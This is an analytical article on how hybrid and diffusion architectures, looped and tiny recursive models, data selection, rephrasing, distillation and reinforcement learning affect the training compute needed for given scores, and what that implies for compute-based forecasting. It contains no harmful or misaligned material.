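Some of the largest open-weight models of 2026 are hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 series uses Gated DeltaNet, and its 27-billion-parameter model keeps full attention in 16 of 64 layers (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026, *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*). Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the recurrent layer from *Kimi Linear* for three of every four attention layers, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

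Alibaba's clearest evidence on the architecture comes from a smaller experiment in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). It compares three mixture-of-experts models, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and each trained on 480 billion tokens. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the full-attention model scored 49.9 per cent, a model with mostly sliding-window layers scored 51.2, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 53.8. The hybrid beat full attention on every benchmark except EvalPlus, a programming test. The comparison holds the number of tokens fixed and gives no compute-equivalent gain.

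The same report describes a much larger compute saving for a finished model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next roughly matches Alibaba's earlier 397-billion-parameter flagship with about a ninth of the training FLOP. It has 6 billion active parameters instead of 17 billion and trained on about a third as many tokens. But the switch to recurrent layers can't explain the saving, because the earlier model, from the Qwen 3.5 series, was already a hybrid. Alibaba also changed the optimizer and the connections between layers, and added 51 billion parameters in lookup tables that take almost no compute to use.

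Architecture tests that stop before post-training can also miss problems. Alibaba removed position information from the attention layers and found little difference at first. During post-training, however, the models without it were much more likely to generate text endlessly. *Kimi Linear* also leaves out this information and reports better results on long texts, so the effect probably depends on the rest of the design.

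Moonshot tested its hybrid at a larger scale before building Kimi K3. It trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with an identical recipe, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid did better on every task in the comparison. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous model, K2. That figure combines the effects of the recurrent layers, sparser experts, new connections between layers, and better data and training methods, so the recurrent layers alone could account for a much smaller gain.

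Moonshot may not have chosen a hybrid mainly to save training compute. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear and part of a wider trend towards models that are cheaper to run. Kimi Linear has two advantages over full attention that training FLOP doesn't measure. It needs up to 75 per cent less memory for earlier tokens, and it can generate text up to six times as fast when the context is a million tokens long.

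## What do diffusion, looped and tiny recursive models get from the same compute?

Diffusion and looped language models usually get less from each training FLOP than an ordinary transformer does. Diffusion models have needed 3 to 32 times as much compute to reach the same loss, depending on the design and on how researchers measure the loss. A looped model that runs its middle layers four times seems to need about twice as much. Tiny recursive networks appear to do far better, because they solve many puzzles from a hard benchmark after very little training, but they can't do anything else.

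### The 16-fold gap

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead trains on texts with a random share of the tokens blanked out, and learns to predict the missing tokens from the words on both sides. To generate text, it starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes. It can fill several blanks per pass, so it can write faster than an autoregressive model.

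In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained masked diffusion and autoregressive models on the same data, using from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Loss fell at about the same rate for both as compute increased, but the diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, suggest two reasons for the gap. The first is that an autoregressive model is trained to predict tokens in only one order, while a diffusion model is trained to predict them in any order. The second is that an autoregressive model learns from its error on every token in a text, while a diffusion model learns only from its errors on the tokens that were blanked out.

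Other kinds of diffusion need even more compute than masked diffusion. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) used a less noisy training objective to reduce the compute masked diffusion needs to about 14 times that of an autoregressive model. Uniform diffusion needed about 23 times as much as an autoregressive model. It replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks, so the model also has to work out which tokens are wrong. A third type, designed to reuse earlier computation while generating, needed about 32 times as much.

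These factors compare loss, and benchmark scores only partly match them. Sahoo and colleagues trained an autoregressive model, a masked diffusion model and a uniform diffusion model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 2.1 trillion tokens each. The autoregressive model averaged 57 per cent over six common benchmarks, and the two diffusion models each averaged 47. But after fine-tuning on school mathematics, uniform diffusion scored 65.8 per cent on GSM8K, the autoregressive model 62.9 and masked diffusion 58.8. The 2.9-point lead could be chance, since the test has 1,319 questions. Even so, uniform diffusion needs 23 times the compute to match the autoregressive model's loss, so it should have scored well below that model if benchmark scores followed loss.

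### Why the losses are hard to compare

An autoregressive model's loss is calculated from the exact probability it assigns to a text. For a diffusion model, that probability depends on the order in which it fills in the blanks, and there are too many orders to add up. Researchers therefore usually report an upper bound on the loss, calculated as the average loss over random orders.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives it a probability of 0.04 if it fills in the left token first and 0.01 if it fills in the right one first. The two losses are 3.22 and 4.61, and the reported figure is their average, 3.91. A model that picked an order at random would produce this text with a probability of 0.025, a loss of 3.69. Diffusion models usually fill in the token they are most confident about first. If that is the left token here, the loss is 3.22.

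In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact loss for this most-confident-first order. They trained about 1,700 models and included attention's operations in the FLOP count. They also tested block diffusion, in which the model writes blocks from left to right but fills in the tokens within each block in any order. Some of their models used an encoder to read the finished text and a decoder to fill in the current block.

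| Diffusion design | Compute needed, relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored with the upper bound | 17.8 |
| Same models, scored with the exact loss | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, encoder and decoder | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, encoder and decoder | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, encoder and decoder | 3.0 |

Changing the scoring alone cuts the factor by more than a quarter, although on the fitted curves it lowers the loss at 10²⁰ FLOP only from about 2.83 to 2.78. The exact score assumes the model fills in one token at a time, so it may not apply to the parallel generation that makes diffusion fast. Smaller blocks also reduce that speed. With blocks of one token, the model would write from left to right like an ordinary language model, so it's not surprising that the gap narrows as the blocks shrink.

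It is unclear whether the gap closes in larger runs. In Wang and colleagues' fits, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the factor by about 14 per cent for the whole-text design, but only about 2 per cent for the encoder-decoder design with blocks of 32. In an extra test at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, three times the largest budget in the fit, the gap for the encoder-decoder models was almost exactly as predicted.

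The largest runs are more encouraging for diffusion but harder to interpret. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained a uniform diffusion model with 10 billion parameters, using 10²² FLOP. Its loss matched the trend that DeepSeek had published for its autoregressive models, but DeepSeek used different data and a different tokenizer. Von Rütte and colleagues also warn that their loss isn't directly comparable with an autoregressive one, because it mixes predictions of whole texts with predictions of how a given prompt continues. The loss gap between uniform and masked diffusion shrank from 3.2 per cent at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.7 per cent at 10²¹, so a ranking of the two from small runs may not hold for larger ones.

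### When text is scarce

These comparisons all use fresh text, but Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models on only 25 to 100 million tokens, repeated for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and more training made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. The blanks that a diffusion model fills in fall in different places on each pass, so it rarely has to fill in the same set twice and is less likely to memorize the text.

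They estimate that diffusion overtakes at

C ≈ 192 × U^2.174

where U is the number of different tokens available. For 100 million tokens, that is about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 15,000 times the compute for a single pass with a model of the usual best size. For the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 200,000 times what Meta spent. Nobody should trust the formula that far outside its range, but it does suggest that diffusion pays off only when text is very scarce relative to compute.

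Even this advantage may have little to do with diffusion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at 100 million tokens. With the usual settings, diffusion again did better, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. The researchers then used much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so makes memorizing harder. The autoregressive model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48, which is effectively a tie because the diffusion figure is an upper bound.

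Researchers have also given autoregressive models some of the variety that diffusion training gets from the same text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoregressive model on 75 million tokens. They replaced some tokens with random ones, reversed some texts and sometimes had the model predict a token further ahead. The best loss fell from 4.015 to 3.805. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's advantage to the random removal of tokens. However, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that noise helps autoregressive models but doesn't fully close the gap. The results with strong weight decay suggest that such changes to autoregressive models are enough at small scale, but no one has run the comparison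 at the scale of a commercial model.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model has a few layers at the start, a middle block that it runs several times, and a few layers at the end. Each run of the block refines the result of the previous one. The block uses the same parameters every time, so extra loops add compute without adding anything to store. Training compute is then approximately

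C = 6 × (N_once + r × N_loop) × D

where r is the number of loops, N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated block and N_once is the number in the other layers. The 6ND rule, applied to the stored parameters, would therefore give too low a figure.

Looped models look best when compared with models of the same size. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter looped model that beat an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, by 3 points on a collection of benchmarks. But their model repeats the middle third of its layers, so each extra loop adds about a third to the compute needed to process a token. The result is useful to someone with limited memory, but it doesn't show that looping saves compute.

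Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared designs at equal compute. Every model ran 20 layers per token. The ordinary one had 20 different layers, while the looped ones had a shorter middle block that they ran 2, 4 or 8 times. Across 116 training runs, the losses fitted the Chinchilla formula if the number of parameters was replaced with

effective parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

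The exponent measures how much repeating a layer helps, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as adding a new layer). At 0.46, a block run four times performs like one about 1.9 times its size, but takes four times the compute. A looped model with 410 million parameters then performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

More loops made the loss worse at every compute budget. In a larger test at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 higher than the ordinary model's. According to the curve fitted to the ordinary models, an ordinary model could have reached the same loss as the looped one with a little under half the compute, although the constants in that fit are uncertain. Better designs may reduce the penalty. When Schwethelm and colleagues added several parallel channels to carry information between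 loops, the exponent rose to 0.65. A common shortcut that trains only the last few loops lowered the exponent to 0.38.

The best-known looped models are Huginn, by Geiping and colleagues, and Ouro, both from 2025. Schwethelm and colleagues say these models, which have up to about 3 billion parameters, often match much larger transformers but take more compute to train as the number of loops rises. They also cite comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse than ordinary models on loss and factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning. Mixture-of-experts models show roughly the opposite pattern. If the looped-model results hold, comparisons based on loss underestimate how well looped models do on reasoning tasks.

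### Tiny networks for one kind of puzzle

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from 2025, has 7 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has about 58,000 times as many. TRM runs a small network repeatedly to revise a draft answer. An earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), does this with two networks that update at different rates. Both became known for their scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

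These networks can't attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained them on that puzzle's examples, whereas a language model can read the examples in its prompt. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers turn each puzzle into 1,000 variants, for instance by swapping colours or rotating the grid. They also train the network on the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not on the test grids. Each puzzle has its own learned label, and at test time the network gets only that label and the test grid.

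*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a trained TRM got much of its score from solving many variants of a puzzle and taking the most common answer. The network depended completely on the puzzle labels. It reached most of its performance after the first step, so repeated revision mattered less than one would expect from a recursive model.

An ordinary transformer can do about as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small one from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which Vakde says is level with TRM and HRM, and 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. If the card ran at 10¹⁴ operations per second, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a 20-millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP cutoff. The low compute therefore seems to come from training on one kind of puzzle,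 whether or not the network is recursive.

Specialized systems have since improved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this year's winning entry scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03 per cent for last year's winner. General models are now tested on ARC-AGI-3, which puts them in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organizers' standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with a special set-up, Faisal reports. TRM couldn't be tested on ARC-AGI-3 in its published form, because the test provides no example grids to train on.

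### Why a puzzle score says little about general ability

Vakde's model scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training, while a curve fitted to general language models would predict a score near zero for that much compute. Anyone predicting a score on a single benchmark from compute also has to know whether the developer trained the model for that benchmark.

The forecast for general ability still holds because it rests on a different assumption. A benchmark score is informative about other abilities only because models trained on broad text tend to do well or badly on many tests together. This doesn't apply to a network trained only on coloured grids. In the procedure above, its vocabulary is only ten colours and two special symbols, so it can't take an MMLU question as input. A general model uses its parameters and training for languages, facts, programming and much else,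 with only a tiny part going to grid puzzles.

A fairer comparison would give every model the same task-specific training before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. If a large language model trained on the same puzzle variants still did no better than TRM, its extra compute would be of little use for these puzzles. Showing that general ability needs less compute would require a small training run that produces a single model that does well on many unrelated tests.

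Narrow ability alone can still matter for a compute cutoff. If a dangerous ability is narrow and easy to practise, such as designing one class of harmful molecule, a specialist model might acquire it with far less compute than any general model would need.

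## How far can better data and distillation replace compute?

In controlled experiments, better training text has reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by about 2 to 5 times, though the reduction varies widely between benchmarks and may shrink in very large runs. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can cut the small model's own training compute much further. But someone has to train the larger model first, and FLOP counts often exclude the compute used to do that.

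### Choosing the text

Developers get much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam and repetition. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 experiments on how to filter it. At each model size, they fixed the architecture and training settings so that only the text differed. The most effective step was a simple classifier that scored each page by its resemblance to examples of good text, including answers from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. A 7-billion-parameter model scored from 35 to 44 per cent on MMLU, depending on the details of the filter.

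Their final 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens and scored 64 per cent. Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times as much compute. That ratio overstates what the data contributed, because Meta trained a small model on far more text than is efficient, which makes it cheaper to run. By the refitted Chinchilla constants, the difference in size and tokens between the two runs is worth only about 2.5 times the compute if both developers had split their compute well. The better text therefore made up for something closer to 2.5-fold. (Meta had also filtered its own text, so this isn't a comparison with raw web pages.)

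The strongest later controlled study is Apple's *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which trained more than 500 models with about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. It chose web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks and kept the top 10 per cent of the text. Reaching the same performance took 2.1 times less compute than with the DataComp-LM filter and 4.7 times less than with lightly cleaned web text.

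However, the 2.1-fold saving applies fairly narrowly. On 39 other benchmarks, a larger model trained on this text averaged 44.2, while one trained on DataComp-LM's selection averaged 46.3. When the researchers chose text to suit the 39 benchmarks and tested on the original ten, the new method was barely ahead, at 65.0 against 64.8. So most of its advantage came from choosing text to suit the tests, which resembles, in milder form, the training on test tasks that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied.

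### Why scores move more than loss

Loss on the training text can't show which dataset is better, because simple, repetitive text is easy to predict. Loss on a fixed held-out text is a fairer measure, but it averages over every kind of token, while a benchmark tests a small part of what the model has learned. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites work by Saada and colleagues in which a quality filter improved benchmark scores but not the loss on high-quality text.

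The Apple study shows how much the choice of training text can change individual scores. The four models below each have 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 140 billion tokens, so they used the same compute. In the Lambada test, a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Text chosen to resemble | MMLU | TriviaQA | Lambada |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 |
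| Lambada | 26.2 | 25.5 | 75.5 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 40.4 | 74.0 |

The model trained on Lambada-like text scored close to chance on MMLU, while the one trained on MMLU-like text got more than half the questions right. A forecast based on compute alone would give both models the same score.

Data selection helps most when the useful information is in a limited number of documents. Compared with using an unfiltered version of the same pool, choosing text for all ten benchmarks cut the compute needed by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy's school science questions and 5.2 on MMLU. The factor was only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Almost any ordinary prose teaches that skill, so filtering can't raise the share of useful text much.

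Removing text can have an even larger effect on a single ability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical tokens from the training data. The largest models then had the same loss on medical text as ordinary models trained with over 7,000 times less compute, but their other abilities were not substantially damaged. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of about 30.

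### Do filtering gains last at large budgets?

Strict filters leave too little text for the largest runs. DataComp-LM's filtered dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 405B was, would have to go through it about four times. Earlier work found that repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes.

Even with no shortage of text, the best filter gets looser as compute grows. The Apple researchers fitted the best share of tokens to keep, in per cent, as

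share kept = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Under this formula, the share of data kept is 4 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP and 22 per cent at 10²³. It would reach 100 per cent, or no filtering, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is thousands of times more compute than the largest run in the fit, and the study warns that another formula might describe large budgets better. The study's starting pool had also already been lightly cleaned and contained a lot of rewritten text.

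Mohri and colleagues tested a more extreme option, training on raw Common Crawl. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens, applied five filters to it, and trained models on each version for as many passes as helped. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions, but from 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. Large models even learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

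The crossover needs more compute as the pool grows. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that raw text would overtake a standard set of filters at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest runs. This is a huge extrapolation from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and it concerns loss, not benchmark scores. Still, it makes sense that the figure is much higher than the one from the Apple formula, since, for example, most of raw Common Crawl is not in English and the tests were in English.

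These results suggest that removing the worst text will stay worthwhile for years, but that strict selection saves less compute in the largest runs than in small experiments. Nobody has published a controlled comparison at 10²⁵ FLOP that could confirm this.

### Rewriting the web

If good text is scarce, a developer can use a language model to make more. The model can write new textbooks or stories from a list of topics. It can also rephrase existing web pages, which is now more common, for instance as clear encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers.

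Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters at Meta. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster, and training on generated textbooks alone was clearly worse. The baseline was unfiltered web text, so ordinary filtering might have achieved part of the gain.

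The fits also suggest that the mixture lowers the loss floor, in which case training on ordinary web text could never match the mixture's lowest loss. But rephrased text seemed to help less as models grew than as datasets grew, and the experiments were far too small to measure a floor reliably.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports a similar saving, measured by benchmark scores. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of the company's rephrased data matched the average score reached with 180 billion tokens of a lightly curated web dataset, a 7.7-fold saving. The saving over Nvidia's rephrased dataset was 2.7-fold, which is a better guide to what DatologyAI's method adds, partly because the company started from better web pages than the lightly curated dataset contains. As with filtering, the gains were uneven. At 1 billion parameters,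 the ARC-Easy score rose from 55.9 to 70.7 per cent, while WinoGrande rose only from 53.9 to 56.0.

Rewriting the text also takes compute. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a 7-billion-parameter model rewrites a third of the training text for a 1-billion-parameter model, the rewriting adds (2 × 7 × ⅓) / (6 × 1), or 78 per cent, to the training compute. Reading the original pages adds more. A 5- to 10-fold saving would then be 3- to 6-fold at best, unless other models are trained on the same text.

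Rephrasing training text takes little compute compared with training a large model. An 8-billion-parameter model could rewrite a third of Llama 3.1 405B's training text with about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the larger model's training compute. The rewriter doesn't need to be very capable either, since Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than text from an 8-billion one. So rephrasing seems to save compute mainly by presenting existing knowledge in a form that is easier to learn. For a large model, most of that saving probably remains after counting the compute used for rewriting.

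### Learning from a teacher

Ordinary training shows a model only which token came next. If the text reads "I really like chocolate", the model isn't shown that "coffee" was also plausible. In distillation, a "teacher" model supplies a probability for every possible token, perhaps 0.5 for "chocolate", 0.2 for "coffee" and almost nothing for "seventeen", and a "student" model learns to match them. The student therefore gets more information from each token of text. Training on text that a stronger model wrote is a cruder form of distillation.

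Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Using the approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, their full cost formula is

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and D_S are the student's parameter count and number of training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

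A distillation scaling law predicts a student model's loss to within about 1 per cent from its size, its training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss. A better teacher improves the student up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it well and gets worse.

Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on which of the three costs a developer has to pay:

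- If the teacher already exists, or will be useful for other things, distillation gives a lower loss for the same compute up to some budget. That budget grows with the size of the student. Beyond it, ordinary training does at least as well.
- If the developer has to train a teacher just to make one student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss. The compute for the teacher would have done more good in the student.

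These experiments used one dataset, C4, for both teachers and students. In practice, a teacher may have learned from private data or extensive reinforcement learning, and its outputs could pass on abilities that the student's developer had no other way to train. The law describes loss on web text, so it doesn't cover that case.

### Minitron 4B and its parent

Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how much the method of counting compute can matter. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. They measured it from Google's Flan-UL2, which they list at 10^23.1 FLOP, to the later Minitron 4B, which they list at 10^21.4 FLOP.

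*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made the model. The researchers started with Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. They ran 1,024 text samples through it to find the parts that contributed least, then removed those parts, a process called pruning. They retrained the smaller network by distillation, with the original as teacher. They pruned and retrained in two stages, first down to about 8 billion parameters and then to 4.19 billion, and report 94 billion training tokens for each of the two smaller models.

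The 6ND rule gives 6 × (4.19 × 10⁹) × (9.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the last stage, which is 10^21.4. The figure in the regression therefore covers only the retraining of the final model. Training the parent took 6 × (1.56 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, over 300 times as much. Adding the missing costs one at a time gives:

| Compute included | Total FLOP | Compared with Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|
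| Retraining the 4B model | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 53 times less |
| Also running the teacher for it | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 24 times less |
| Also making the 8B model in between | 1.3 × 10²² | 10 times less |
| Also training the 15B parent | 7.6 × 10²³ | 6 times more |

If all of the 15B parent's compute is counted toward Minitron 4B, the 50-fold saving becomes a 6-fold increase. Counting all of it is arguably unfair, since Nvidia also uses the 15B model for other things. But even if the parent's compute is split equally between the 15B, 8B and 4B models, Minitron 4B still took about twice as much compute as Flan-UL2. These totals leave out the short trial runs Nvidia used to choose each model's shape.

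The omission probably affects the comparison of developers too. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, Nvidia is about 62 times as efficient as small developers, slightly ahead of Microsoft, whose Phi models also benefited from uncounted compute. Mertens and colleagues do list teacher models as a possible part of a company's "secret sauce".

Distillation is widespread. Busbridge and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Apple's models as examples, and Nvidia has since compressed an 8-billion-parameter hybrid model to 4 billion in *Minitron-SSM* (2025).

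### Which compute matters for a forecast?

Nvidia did reduce the total compute it needed. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that training all three sizes from scratch on equal amounts of text would have taken 1.8 times as much compute as training the largest and compressing it twice. The rest of the apparent 50-fold saving comes from not counting the compute used to train the parent model.

For predicting what a particular developer can build, though, the compute it uses itself matters more than the total. A developer with a suitable parent model can start from there without repeating the parent's training. In one of Nvidia's tests, a 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch scored 24 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing, while a pruned and distilled model scored 42 per cent with the same additional compute. A forecast based only on the developer's own compute would miss that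 gap, so forecasters also need to consider which models the developer can use. Pruning requires a copy of the parent's parameters, while training on a model's written answers requires only the ability to use the model, with or without permission.

Total compute matters more for predicting when a new ability will first appear, because no existing model has that ability yet for a student to learn from. Under Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law, even a student with unlimited size and data only matches its teacher's loss. Some real students did slightly better than their teachers, but distillation mainly transfers existing abilities to cheaper models. A developer trying to go well beyond the best available teacher still has to supply the compute or find a better method.

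## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning weaken the link?

Pre-training compute, which 6ND usually counts, is no longer enough to predict how well a finished model does at mathematics, science or programming. Reinforcement learning has raised scores on such tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though it probably added less than a fifth to the training compute of early reasoning models. Scores also depend on how long a model reasons before it answers, and training compute does not include the compute used for that reasoning. Total training compute may become a better predictor again as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of it, but there is little evidence for this yet.

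### Learning from checked answers

In pre-training, a model learns to continue existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks it learns from its own attempts. The developer supplies problems that software can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its intermediate steps, and the software gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

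In the basic set-up that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe, each training step uses 48 problems and 16 attempts at each. The method compares every attempt with the average for the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Pre-training therefore still matters, because a model has to solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can make it do so reliably.

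A model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning without being shown how. Any behavior that leads to right answers more often, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, becomes more common during training, and many of these behaviors make the answers longer.

Reinforcement learning takes roughly 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model produces, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. Even if every attempt had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, the training would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 0.4 per cent of the 6ND estimate for Llama 3 8B.

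After training, a model uses compute only to generate answers. A model with 37 billion active parameters uses 3.7 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate a 500-token answer and 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate a 15,000-token one. Performance depends on the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating answers, and whoever runs the model can still change the last of these.

### What is reasoning training worth?

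Techniques applied after training had weakened the link between training compute and scores even before reasoning models existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser, writing better prompts and picking the best of several answers. Most raised scores as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would, and some as much as multiplying it by more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The researchers took these gains from published results and ran no new experiments. Different techniques helped with different tasks.

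OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Epoch AI later estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which GPT-4o's pre-training compute would have needed to increase to match o1. Epoch fitted an S-curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models and estimated a factor of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

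The gain varied with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain at its longest reasoning budget was four times as large on a mock version of AIME, the mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning barely helped models write fiction or guess where a photograph was taken. Most benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to mark, and such tasks are also the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, so the average gain on real work could be smaller.

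Epoch AI thinks o1 took less than 20 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o. Adding the reinforcement learning to the FLOP count would therefore have barely helped to predict a ninefold gain.

Users can switch off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning, so the gain from training can be roughly separated from the gain from longer answers. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally. Since the gains multiply, a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. But even with extended reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half attributed to training probably came from longer answers.

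All of these figures rest on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They may also be too low, because the later GPT models used to fit the curve had better methods as well as more compute. The curve attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute, so it overstates the effect of extra compute and underestimates how much would be needed to match a given improvement.

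### How predictable is a reinforcement-learning run?

Khatri and colleagues tried to give reinforcement learning the kind of scaling law that pre-training has. Their experiments took more than 400,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's GB200 chips, including a single run of 100,000 hours. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before it starts, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is.

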